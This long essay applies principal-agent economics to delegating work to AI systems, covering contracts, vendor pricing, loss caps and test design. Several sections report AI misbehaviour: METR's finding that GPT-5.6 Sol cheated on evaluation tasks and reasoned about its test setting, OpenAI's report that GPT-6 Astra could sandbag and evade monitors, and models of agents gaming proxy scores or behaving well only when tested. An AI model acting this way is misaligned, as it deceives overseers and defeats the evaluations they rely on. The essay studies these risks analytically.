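In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) gave small, publicly available models a set of mathematics problems and recorded how many tokens each answer took. On the curves they fitted to the results, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters needed about 980 tokens before it got anything right, and its accuracy levelled off at 75 per cent. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters began to get answers right at about 180 tokens, and its accuracy levelled off at 82 per cent. A principal who took tokens as a sign of effort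 would pay the DeepSeek model more for worse answers.

Token counts are hard to interpret even for a single model. A long answer may mean that the problem was hard, that the model checked its work, or that it repeated steps without making progress. Sreenivas and Larson let each model answer every problem once and then counted the correct answers that fell within each length, so their curves can't distinguish between these explanations. They did not test whether a model improved when made to think longer about the same problem.

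### Meeting the target without doing the work

If inputs are a poor guide, the principal can pay for results, but then she has to choose which results to measure. In 1991 Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Suppose the human buyer is willing to put in ten hours of care a week for a flat salary. He doesn't mind how he divides them between finding low prices and checking that suppliers are reliable, but the company can measure only prices. Even the smallest bonus for low prices will then lead him to spend all ten hours on prices. If reliability matters enough, the company does better to pay no bonus.

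That solution relies on the buyer doing part of the job without a reward, out of habit or pride. A learned system has whatever aims its training produced. Engineers who stop using an imperfect score lose a means of shaping the system's behaviour, and they cannot count on professional pride to replace it. Language models do pick up a good deal from the human text they learn from, which may partly make up for the loss. Engineers face the same difficulty with recommenders that learn from clicks or viewing time.

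Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models this kind of agent without assuming that it is lazy. A firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, which the agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score, such as passing a performance test without delivering the software. Diverting an amount *b* adds *ψ* log(1 + *b*/*b*₀) to the agent's objective, where *ψ* is the weight on the score and *b*₀ sets how quickly the gains tail off. Pinter assumes that the agent also values the firm's profit, so, ignoring the risk of economy-wide losses that the model also includes, it diverts capacity until *ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*) equals the profit from one more unit of useful work.

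If *ψ* is 3, *b*₀ is 1 and each unit of useful work earns a profit of 1, an agent with ten units diverts two of them. If that profit rises to 1.5, it diverts only one. It uses all ten units in both cases, so measuring its activity would not reveal the diversion. Pinter studies whether market prices can limit such diversion across an economy. He based his estimates of its size on parameter values that AI models suggested as plausible, so those estimates are weak evidence.

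### What a skill test measured

Economists distinguish a hidden action from a hidden type, which is a lasting trait that the principal cannot observe. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) applies this distinction to companies that adopt language models. A company cannot see what a model has learned, but it can screen candidates with standard tests (benchmarks), read the developers' published documents, and then check the models' outputs. With a learned system, a principal mostly wants to know about type, meaning how skilled the system is and what its training has led it to pursue.

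A test of skill only works if the candidate attempts the task. In June 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

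METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would face. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

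| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving the attempts out does not solve the problem, because METR then has no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considers none of the figures robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied.

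A principal who wants the work done as instructed should look at the lowest figure. She still wouldn't know how skilled the model is, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the work properly. Its skill and its aims both affect the score, and she can't separate their effects from the score alone. The shortcut isn't necessarily low effort, since getting at a hidden test suite can take considerable ingenuity. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed trait of the model.

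### Reading the reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought looks like the best evidence because an employer can't read a human buyer's thoughts, but might read that an AI agent noticed a suspicious catalogue page and followed it anyway.

A system's chain of thought is useful for monitoring only if it reflects what the system is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The accompanying model card, quoted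 in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide what it was doing, so they show that it can do this but are weak evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

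In June, METR had warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection. It was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because that suggested OpenAI would also catch worse conduct. Astra's lower count could mean better behaviour, worse detection or some of each. If the monitors in the simulation relied partly on the chain of thought, a model that wrote down less of its reasoning would be flagged less often for the same conduct.

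Future models may put even less of their reasoning into readable text. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so more of the processing happens without producing words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were mainly concerned about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all.

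### The vendor's effort

The economics of effort still applies to the vendor, which bears the cost of every token and decides which model answers a request and how long it may work. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out in *Teaming Up with AI* that the two common ways of charging for AI give the vendor a reason to make these decisions badly. Suppose a thousand tokens cost the vendor 0.4 cents to produce and sell for 1 cent. If the customer pays by the token, every thousand extra tokens earn the vendor 0.6 cents, whether or not they improve the answer. If the customer pays a flat monthly fee, the same tokens lose the vendor 0.4 cents, so it has a reason to use fewer tokens or a cheaper model.

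A vendor that charges by the token could also misreport its token counts. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) describes this as moral hazard in Holmström's sense. A model might produce the word "Damascus" as two tokens, and a dishonest vendor could claim four, because the customer sees the same word either way. The paper recommends charging by the character, which customers can count themselves. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) instead proposes a way to audit the vendor's counts.

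Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as preliminary evidence that AI agents behave as if they were maximising profit. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed a decline in its performance on complex engineering tasks to two changes. Anthropic had let the model decide how long to think, and had introduced an effort setting with a medium default. The case is better evidence about Anthropic than about the model, since Anthropic chose the default and pays for the computing. The changes also aimed to shorten the wait for an answer, so saving money may not have been the only motive.

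### A contract for the choice of model

Sreenivas and Larson worked out what a customer should pay an agent, here a vendor, whose choices she can't see. The agent specialises in one type of task and buys tokens from publicly available models. It chooses between a cheap model and a more capable, expensive one, and decides how many tokens to use. The customer sees only how accurate the answers are and pays the agent a share *α* of the answers' value.

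Accuracy rises with tokens and then levels off, following *M*(1 − exp(−*kx*)). Here *M* is the model's ceiling, *k* is how quickly accuracy approaches it, and *x* is the number of tokens beyond an initial stretch that yields no correct answers. The agent adds tokens until the cost of one more equals what the agent would earn from it. If each token costs *c* and the agent's share is *α*, it stops at *x* = ln(*α*/*τ*)/*k*, where *τ* = *c*/(*Mk*). It then compares its profit from each model. Usually, the agent uses the cheap model until *α* reaches a threshold and then switches.

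Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to real models. For Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the mathematics problems, they calculated a threshold of 0.367. Putting their fitted values into the formulas gives the agent's position at that share, with costs and profits in units of what one percentage point of accuracy is worth to the customer:

| | 1-billion model | 3-billion model |
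|---|---|---|
| Cost per token | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Tokens used per question | 695 | 592 |
| Accuracy | 47% | 70% |
| Total token cost | 3.5 | 11.8 |
| Agent's profit | About 14 | About 14 |

A customer who watched the token count would see it fall by about 100 when the agent switched to a model that gets 50% more answers right.

Her best offer is the threshold share, which leaves her 0.633 of the value of 70 per cent accuracy, or about 44.6. With the small model she can keep at most 37.2, by offering a share of about 0.14. If she could see which model the agent used, she could insist on the large one for a share of only 0.23 and keep about 49, so she loses roughly 4.4 because the choice is hidden. Unlike in the buyer's contract, this loss doesn't involve luck or risk. It arises because she can't charge the agent a fee in advance, so every extra point she offers to improve its choices comes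 out of her own return. No share will persuade the agent to use the better model if the extra accuracy isn't worth the extra cost to the two of them together.

Sreenivas and Larson trained a simple learning program for 2,000 rounds of 16 questions each to see whether an agent could find the threshold without knowing the formulas. For the Llama pair, the program switched at 0.409, compared with a calculated threshold of 0.367. Across the pairs of models, the learned thresholds were typically within 10 to 15 per cent of the calculated ones. A second program, in the customer's role, settled on a share close to the best one.

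That agreement is weaker support than it looks. Sreenivas and Larson set the token prices themselves, mostly at levels where switching would occur, so the experiments can't show how often real vendors are near a threshold. They also gave the agent's program the mathematical form of the solution to speed up learning, although a version without that help showed similar trends more slowly. When they had a stronger language model make the decisions, it mostly chose the right model but not the right number of tokens.

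The main version of the model also assumes that the customer can check accuracy for free. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment, by Talgam-Cohen and others, in which checking costs money. A vendor chooses among three OpenAI models, and the customer sees the length of each answer for free but has to pay to compare it with a reference answer. In the best contract, she pays $0.03 for long answers without checking them. She checks the short ones and pays $0.47 for each that compares well with the reference. This left her 14 per cent better off than paying by length alone. The calculation assumes that each model writes long answers at a fixed rate, so a vendor could undermine it by instructing the cheapest model to pad its answers.

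Paying for results therefore recreates the multitasking problem with the vendor. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite advice from Amazon that a company using AI for recruitment might pay a set amount for each candidate successfully screened and another for each hire. The vendor then has a reason to build a system that produces hires, even if they leave after three months.

### Testing a copy

Principal-agent theory still applies reasonably well if the agent is the company behind the software. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen would also treat the AI itself as a payoff-maximiser. They acknowledge that this partly conflates AI agents with their providers, but think that agents may absorb their providers' goals in training, and they cite evidence that language models can understand and react to economic incentives. Dowding and Taylor distinguish the two, arguing that an algorithm can't exploit a user's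 ignorance but the company that deploys it can, for instance by steering shoppers towards products with higher markups. When a recommendation turns out badly, the user can't easily tell whether the company exploited her or the algorithm made a mistake that the company would also like to fix.

Paying the company for results gives it a reason to choose a better model and test it properly, but doesn't guarantee that it knows what the model has learned. A model can, however, be tested in ways a job applicant can't. Developers, and outsiders with enough access, can make a thousand copies of it, give them all the same morning's work with one invoice changed, and then erase their memories. If a principal can find out in advance what the system does, she doesn't need it to be motivated by a reward.

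Inspecting the software is of limited help. Dowding and Taylor note that engineers could in principle follow every calculation behind a decision, but nobody has the time or working memory. The system may also rely on patterns that mean nothing to a person. Dowding and Taylor recommend relying on outside evaluation, as airline passengers trust safety standards without understanding aircraft.

Testing copies of an agent has limits too. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it. A result also applies only to the version and settings tested, and a vendor can change the default effort level the following week. Copying also multiplies mistakes, because every copy of an agent may misread a catalogue page the same way, while a clerk who misreads it places one bad order.

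Outside testers also depend on the vendor. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited chain of thought and to a version without some of its safeguards, but a confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the published text. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

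## How much authority is safe when a system's aims and skill are uncertain?

Even after careful testing, a principal may not be certain of a system's aims. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that she thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that they match hers. If they do, handing over a task gains her 10. If they don't, the system does as much damage as it can, up to some cap *K*. Keeping the task gains her nothing. Delegating is then better on average if 0.95 × 10 is more than 0.05 × *K*, which means that *K* must be below 190. More generally, if the chance of matching aims is *p*, the cap must be below 10*p*/(1 − *p*).

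| Chance that the system's aims match hers | Delegation pays if the cap is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 80% | 40 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 95% | 190 |
| 99% | 990 |
| 99.9% | 9,990 |

Near the bottom of the table, small differences in confidence matter a lot. If a principal accepts a cap of 190 because she believes the chance is 95 per cent, but it is really 90, she loses 10 on average. The rule is also based only on averages, so she should accept a lower cap if a loss of 190 would ruin her.

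This principal only needs to know how much damage a misaligned system could cause. Unlike the customer buying a laptop, she doesn't need to know exactly how the system's aims differ from hers, and her calculation doesn't include effort.

### One kind of decision or every decision

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, distinguish three factors that the numbers above combine. Alignment is how closely the agent's objectives match the principal's, accuracy is how good the agent's beliefs about the world are, and reach is the set of options and problems the agent can access.

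They first ask when a principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision. If the agent shares her values, the answer comes from earlier work by Dorst and colleagues, who called the condition total trust. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity *X* to be at least *t*, she must also expect it to be at least *t*:

E[*X* | the agent's estimate of *X* ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*, for every *X* and every *t*

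If values may differ, the condition concerns what she would prefer after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. Call this its profile. With *u* for her utility and *v* for the agent's, any two options *a* and *b* must satisfy:

if E[*u*(*a*) | profile] > E[*u*(*b*) | profile], then E_agent[*v*(*a*)] > E_agent[*v*(*b*)]

Whenever the principal would strictly prefer *a*, the agent must strictly prefer it too. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and aims, that an indifferent agent might choose either way, and that the principal prefers one guaranteed outcome to another. It also assumes that options can be combined freely, so "*a* if it rains and *b* otherwise" is also an option.

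Their example of a narrower delegation is a bet that costs *x* and pays 1 if it rains. The principal thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain. The agent will forecast either 60 or 40 per cent, and she believes it is so overcautious that rain is certain after a forecast of 60 and impossible after 40. At a price of 0.5, the agent buys the bet exactly when it is going to rain, which earns her 0.25 on average, whereas she would break even by deciding herself. At 0.9, the agent never buys, and neither would she. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by delegating.

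A slightly different bet has a price of 0.9 and is void unless the agent forecasts 60 per cent. The principal would take it, because it counts only when rain is certain, so she gains 0.1 half the time. But when the agent forecasts 60 per cent, it expects to lose 0.3 and turns the bet down. The proof uses the same construction to show that if the two would disagree about any pair of options once the principal knew the agent's profile, that disagreement leaves her worse off in some decision. Delegating everything therefore requires near-perfect alignment and an agent whose beliefs she would adopt as her own.

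The result depends heavily on the word "every", which takes in bets that nobody is likely to be offered, such as one that is void unless a forecast comes out a certain way. Someone who lets an agent run her calendar, email and bank account has delegated a great deal, but far less than the theorem covers, and she can't use it to work out how much misalignment she can tolerate. For that, Herrmann and colleagues compare the results she can expect over the problems likely to arise, and reach matters in that comparison.

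In another of their examples, the principal has access to three boxes. One holds −6, 3 or 9 with equal probability, another −8, −4 or 12, and the last −10, 2 or 3. She leaves a box shut if its average is negative, so if each box is equally likely to come up, she earns 0.67 on average. An agent with the same beliefs and values has access to these boxes and two more, one that holds 1, 2, 3 or 4 and one that always holds 5. If each of the five is equally likely to come up, the agent earns 1.9 on average. She would gain by delegating even if the agent had a small conflict of interest, such as keeping a fee of 1.20 each time.

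Reach can also raise the possible loss. If the agent could open a box holding −1,000, its excellent results with the other five would do little to reassure her unless she were confident about its aims. Giving an AI agent access to a bank account can increase both the gain from delegation and *K*.

### Limiting what a system can influence

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who reduces the harm an AI could do by restricting what it knows. Their main example is a medical treatment that is worth 1 for a patient who needs it and −1 for one who doesn't. Leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer, say a hospital, knows from past data what share of each group of patients needs the treatment. It can also show the AI another attribute, perhaps the timing of a patient's irregular heartbeats, but doesn't know how that attribute relates to need.

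The AI then reports how the need for treatment varies with the attribute, and the hospital treats any group of patients if the report implies that at least half of them need treatment. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned AI gives the most harmful report that agrees with the past data, because the hospital would notice a discrepancy.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 300 of whom need treatment, and would treat none of them without the AI. If the hospital shows the AI an attribute that picks out 100 patients, a misaligned AI can at worst persuade it to treat those 100 needlessly. The AI can't persuade it to treat the other 900, because the hospital would do so only if at least 450 of them needed treatment, and it knows that only 300 patients do. At best, all 100 patients with the attribute need treatment. The attribute therefore limits both the harm and the benefit to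 100 patients.

| Patients who need treatment | Patients the attribute picks out | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 100 | +100 | −100 |
| 300 | 300 | +300 | −300 |
| 400 | Just under 200 | Almost +200 | Almost −200 |
| 400 | 400 | +400 | −600 |

In the last row, the misaligned AI has more room to mislead the hospital. It reports that none of the 400 patients with the attribute need treatment and that two thirds of the other 600 do. This gives the expected total of 400, so the hospital treats all 600, though in the worst case none of them need it.

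The main theorem describes the best available trade-offs between possible benefit and possible harm. On a graph, they form connected straight lines running from full trust in the AI to not using it. In groups where fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, each extra unit of possible benefit adds one unit of possible harm. In groups between those limits, the last part of the benefit adds more than one unit of harm per unit. In the table, for example, going from 200 to 400 adds 200 to the possible benefit but 400 to the possible harm.

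As the hospital gives more weight to the worst case, it first restricts the AI in these middle groups, starting with those furthest from an even split. When the weight passes one half, it stops using the AI in every group. Fudenberg and Liang suggest reading the weight as the probability that the AI is misaligned. In the group where 400 need treatment, the hospital should give the AI full information if that probability is below a third, partial information between a third and a half, and none above a half.

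If the AI is more likely aligned than not, a hospital that cares only about averages should show it the attribute that picks out 300 patients in the first group. Otherwise, the hospital should show it nothing. It would choose the attribute that picks out 100 only if it were exactly indifferent. That attribute suits a hospital that refuses to mistreat more than 100 patients whatever the odds. The threshold is one half because a needless treatment does as much harm as a needed one does good. If it did 19 times as much harm, the hospital would need to be 95 per cent sure the AI is aligned, as in the example with a cap of 190.

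The best case also assumes that the attribute identifies patients who need treatment. If it is unrelated to need, an aligned AI doesn't help the hospital, but a misaligned one can still persuade the hospital to treat the 100 patients, about 70 of them needlessly. This is a reason for more caution than the table suggests. The method also requires controlling what the AI knows, which is easier with a few columns of patient data than with an agent that reads someone's entire inbox.

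### Tests that look like the real task

The principal could also try to learn more about the system by starting with small tasks and stopping after the first loss. With ten planned tasks that each gain 10, she would lose *K* at most once, so delegation is worthwhile if *K* is below 1,900. But this assumes that she notices the loss immediately, and that a misaligned system doesn't behave well at first and cause harm only when the stakes are higher. Herrmann and colleagues similarly suggest learning by trial and error, but note that it becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

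Tests can reveal something about a system before it causes a real loss. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, model a system that may behave well to pass the tests. Each task offers a good action, which gives the principal a payoff of *G*, and a bad one, which gives her −1. If she deploys a misaligned system, it gets *R* from the bad action and −1 from the good one. If she never deploys it, it gets 0.

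She gives it *N* tests and deploys it only if it chooses the good action every time. Crucially, she resets its memory after each test and makes the tests look exactly like the real task. The system knows the rules but not whether it is in a test, so it has to choose the good action with the same probability, *γ*, each time. If *γ* is 0 it fails the first test, and if *γ* is 1 it gets the job but never does what it wants. It does best by choosing the *γ* that maximises

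*γ*^*N* × [*R*(1 − *γ*) − *γ*]

which is *γ* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1). With *R* and *G* both equal to 1 and a 30 per cent chance that the system is misaligned, the formula gives these results:

| Tests | Chance that a misaligned system chooses the good action each time | Chance that it passes every test | Principal's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No tests to pass | 0.40 |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0.66 |
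| 2 | 33% | 11% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% | 0.70 |

A deployer could gain at most 0.70 by deploying only aligned systems, and five tests get her almost all of that gain. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. Testing also has a disciplining effect, because a misaligned system that passes can't detect that the tests are over, so it still chooses the good action some of the time.

Disciplining can benefit the principal more than screening if the system has a strong incentive to be deployed. With *R* equal to 9, a misaligned system will choose the good action up to 90 per cent of the time so that it can choose the bad one the rest of the time. The principal would then gain about 0.8 on average even from a system she knew was misaligned. She can achieve this by running many tests and tolerating slightly more than one bad action in ten, but she has to commit to that rule in advance.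 Without commitment she can still screen, but she can't gain more than she would by deploying only the aligned systems.

Testing doesn't help if the system can tell a test from the real task. A misaligned system will then choose the good action in every test and the bad one afterwards, so she learns nothing from a pass. As in the first row of the table, she should deploy the system only if (1 − *π*)*G* exceeds *π*, the chance that it is misaligned. This is the loss-cap rule with the loss set at 1.

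Partial clues are less damaging. Chen and colleagues prove that screening still works with enough tests, provided that every clue the system might see has at least some minimum probability of appearing in tests. A misaligned system must misbehave after at least one of the clues, or deployment would be worthless to it, and a long enough series of tests will include that clue. The number of tests needed could be very large. If the clue appears in one test in 1,000, a series of 100 tests has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. The guarantee fails if a clue never appears in tests, such as a real payment clearing at a bank. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

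This model describes a calculating opponent, which may be too pessimistic. A system that misbehaves because of a flaw in its training, and isn't trying to pass tests, would fail realistic tests about as often as it fails in use.

A principal might also learn what an agent believes by observing its choices. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is mistaken about what its actions lead to. The principal, who knows what they actually lead to, offers different payments and infers from the agent's choices which of several possible mistakes it is making. The method relies on the agent acting for pay, so it suits a contractor better than a learned system.

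### Building a system for a limited role

Someone who delegates only some decisions may need a different system from someone who delegates them all. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that books flights. If travellers never use it for business trips, perhaps because their employers' rules matter more than market data, its designer can stop training it on those trips and make it better at booking other trips.

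Their numerical example is an abstract grid, but the numbers could stand for how many days before departure to book:

| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family visit | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| City break | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Business trip | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Beach holiday | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The traveller knows her type of trip (the row of the grid), but the agent knows only the market (the column). The loss is the square of the error. If she decides alone, she chooses the average of her row, which is perfect for business trips but gives a loss of 272 for the others. An agent trained on the whole grid chooses the average of its column, for example 14 in Market 1, and she delegates all trips except business trips to it. If the designer leaves the business row out of the training data, the agent chooses 5.33 in Market 1, which is much closer to the best choices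 for the other trips.

| Agent trained on | Average loss if it books every trip | Average loss if she books business trips herself |
|---|---|---|
| All trips | 202 | 54.5 |
| All except business trips | 268 | 5.3 |

The agent that works better with the user performs worse when it acts alone. If she later widens its authority because it has done well, its average loss when booking her business trips will be 1,049, compared with 590 for the agent trained on everything. A good record in a limited role can therefore be a misleading guide to whether to extend that role.

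Greenwood and colleagues show that the gap between the two designs can be arbitrarily large. Finding the best design is also hard, because the designer must choose which kinds of case to leave to the human, and 20 kinds already give about a million combinations. They prove that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of kinds grows. Repeatedly retraining the machine on the cases the human gives it doesn't always find the best design, but it often came fairly close in their simulations. They assume that the human and the machine have the same objective, and that the human knows how well the machine performs on each kind of case.

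When the human has different aims, more information can do harm. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) uses the example of the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. The service automatically investigates the highest-scoring reports, and a social worker decides about the others. Xu supposes that the social worker investigates too rarely, because investigations are a burden to him, but has information about a family that the algorithm lacks.

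An example with invented numbers shows how that can go wrong. Out of 1,000 reports, 400 are true. The agency gains 7 from investigating a true report and loses 3 from investigating a false one, so it wants an investigation whenever the chance of maltreatment is above 30 per cent. The worker investigates only when that chance is above 50 per cent. His judgement is right 80 per cent of the time. Without an algorithm, he investigates every report he finds suspicious, because such a report has a 73 per cent chance of being true, and the agency agrees with all his decisions.

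Now an algorithm sorts the reports into a high-risk half containing 310 true reports and a low-risk half containing 90. In the low-risk half, even a report that he finds suspicious has only a 47 per cent chance of being true. He therefore closes every report in that half, although the agency would want the suspicious ones investigated.

| | True reports investigated | False reports investigated | Value to the agency |
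|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 320 | 120 | 1,880 |
| Worker with the algorithm | 248 | 38 | 1,622 |

The agency can't fix this by making the decisions itself. Investigating the whole low-risk half would lose 600, and investigating the whole high-risk half would be slightly worse than letting the worker decide. A less accurate algorithm would help, as long as it never put a report in a group where fewer than 20 per cent were true, because the worker would then act on his suspicions again.

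Xu proves that delegating a case to a human agent is strictly better only if the agent's information could change his decision and the principal would agree with him either way. The best algorithm may therefore be more informative about one kind of case and less informative about the other. Requiring a human decision in every case, or the most accurate predictions possible, can produce worse decisions than having no human or no algorithm. However, the principal has to know the agent's bias to get this right, and Xu assumes that she does.

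### The inputs nobody can measure well

The gain from delegation is often the easiest factor to estimate. If a task is common and someone can check the answers, a principal can compare the system's results with her own.

The chance that the system's aims match the user's is much harder to estimate. If the system completes 300 independent tests without misbehaving, she can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 per cent of such cases. But this is weak evidence about whether it would behave differently once it recognised that the stakes were real. There is also no large set of past systems with known aims from which to estimate how often systems like this one are misaligned. Putting the chance that the aims match at, say, 95 per cent is therefore mostly a judgement, and two sensible people could disagree enough to reach opposite decisions.

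A cap on an agent's authority is only as reliable as whatever enforces it. A bank can refuse payments above $200, which limits the direct loss from any one payment to $200. The harm an agent could do by forwarding a confidential email is less clear, as is the damage a thousand copies could do before anyone noticed. The value of testing depends on how often a system recognises that it is being tested, which no one can yet estimate with much precision.

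A principal who lacks a good estimate of how likely a system is to act well can instead calculate how confident she would need to be. If she stands to gain 10 or lose *K*, the probability of a good outcome must be above *K*/(*K* + 10) for delegating to be worthwhile. For a possible loss of 40, the threshold is 80 per cent, which might be a reasonable level of confidence after some experience with the system. For a loss of 10,000, it is 99.9 per cent. No current test could justify that much confidence in a system's aims, so she would do better to reduce what it can access.

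## Whose aims does a recommender pursue?

Much of the doubt about a commercial recommender's aims comes from the number of parties it has to satisfy. A shop's ranking has to find products that shoppers want and make money for the shop, while sending sellers and advertisers enough customers to keep them paying. Economists call this common agency, where one agent acts for several principals who want different things. Sellers and advertisers are principals only in a loose sense, since they can't retrain the software, but they can pay the company that does. That company settles the conflict between these parties through the formula it uses to rank products.

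### How a commission changes the order

Suppose a shopper wants a kettle. After paying the price, she would be $20 better off with kettle A and $17 better off with kettle B. The platform earns a commission of $2 if she buys A and $6 if she buys B. It could score each kettle like this:

score = shopper's gain + *λ* × platform's revenue

The number *λ* is the weight that the platform gives to its own revenue.

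| Weight *λ* | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 17 | A |
| 0.5 | 21 | 20 | A |
| 1 | 22 | 23 | B |

The order reverses when *λ* passes 0.75. A shopper who buys the first kettle on the list then loses $3, and she is unlikely to notice because B is a good kettle. B's larger commission doesn't make up for her loss, since it only moves money from B's seller to the platform. If each seller makes $8 on a kettle before commission, a sale of A is worth $28 to the shopper, seller and platform together, and a sale of B is worth $25.

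Advertising enters the score in the same way. If A's maker pays $1.50 per sale for a better position, A's score at *λ* = 1 rises to 23.5 and A returns to the top. Rothschild and colleagues note that firms can signal relevance by paying. A maker whose kettle suits most of the people who see it has more to gain from a good position, but so does a maker with a high profit margin.

Sellers can also influence a ranking without paying. In *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues model sellers, such as Airbnb hosts, who choose how clickable to make their listings. The system doesn't know in advance how much a guest will enjoy the stay, so if it rewards only clicks, a host can rank higher by using a flattering photograph.

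On a social network, the platform's interest is harder to separate from the user's. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. A platform can take a long visit as a sign that the user is enjoying herself, and can also sell more advertising during it. The same term in the score then represents both interests, without a separate term for commission.

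### What a long session can mean

The platform in the kettle example knew exactly how much the shopper would gain, but real platforms rely mostly on proxies such as clicks and viewing time. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues point out in *The Inversion Problem* (2023) that people can click mindlessly, so a system could predict every click correctly and still be wrong about what they want.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, thinking she loves chips, when she was hoping he would take it away. The paper's model gives the user two conflicting sets of preferences. System 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform. System 1 reacts to whatever is on the screen. If a video appeals to system 1, the user watches the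 next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she stays.

Three numbers describe the videos:

- *v* is how much each one is worth to system 2 while she is still interested
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that she is still interested
- *p* is the chance that a video makes system 1 carry on, which the model calls "moreishness"

The time she spends on each video would be worth *W* to her elsewhere. She stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that she gets nothing from watching, but she can't leave until a video fails to tempt system 1. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, each costing her *W*. The totals are:

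- expected gain = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)
- expected videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected gain is negative, she doesn't open the app. With *W* = 1 and *v* = 1.5, the formulas give these results:

| Videos on offer | *q* | *p* | Videos watched | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Hold her interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
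| Much more moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.90 | 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| More moreish than that | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

In two of the rows she watches 14 videos, but she gains seven times as much in one as in the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell the two apart. If it keeps making its videos more moreish because sessions keep getting longer, it will eventually reduce her gain to nothing, and one more increase will make her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the problem arises in their model without greed, though greed would add to it.

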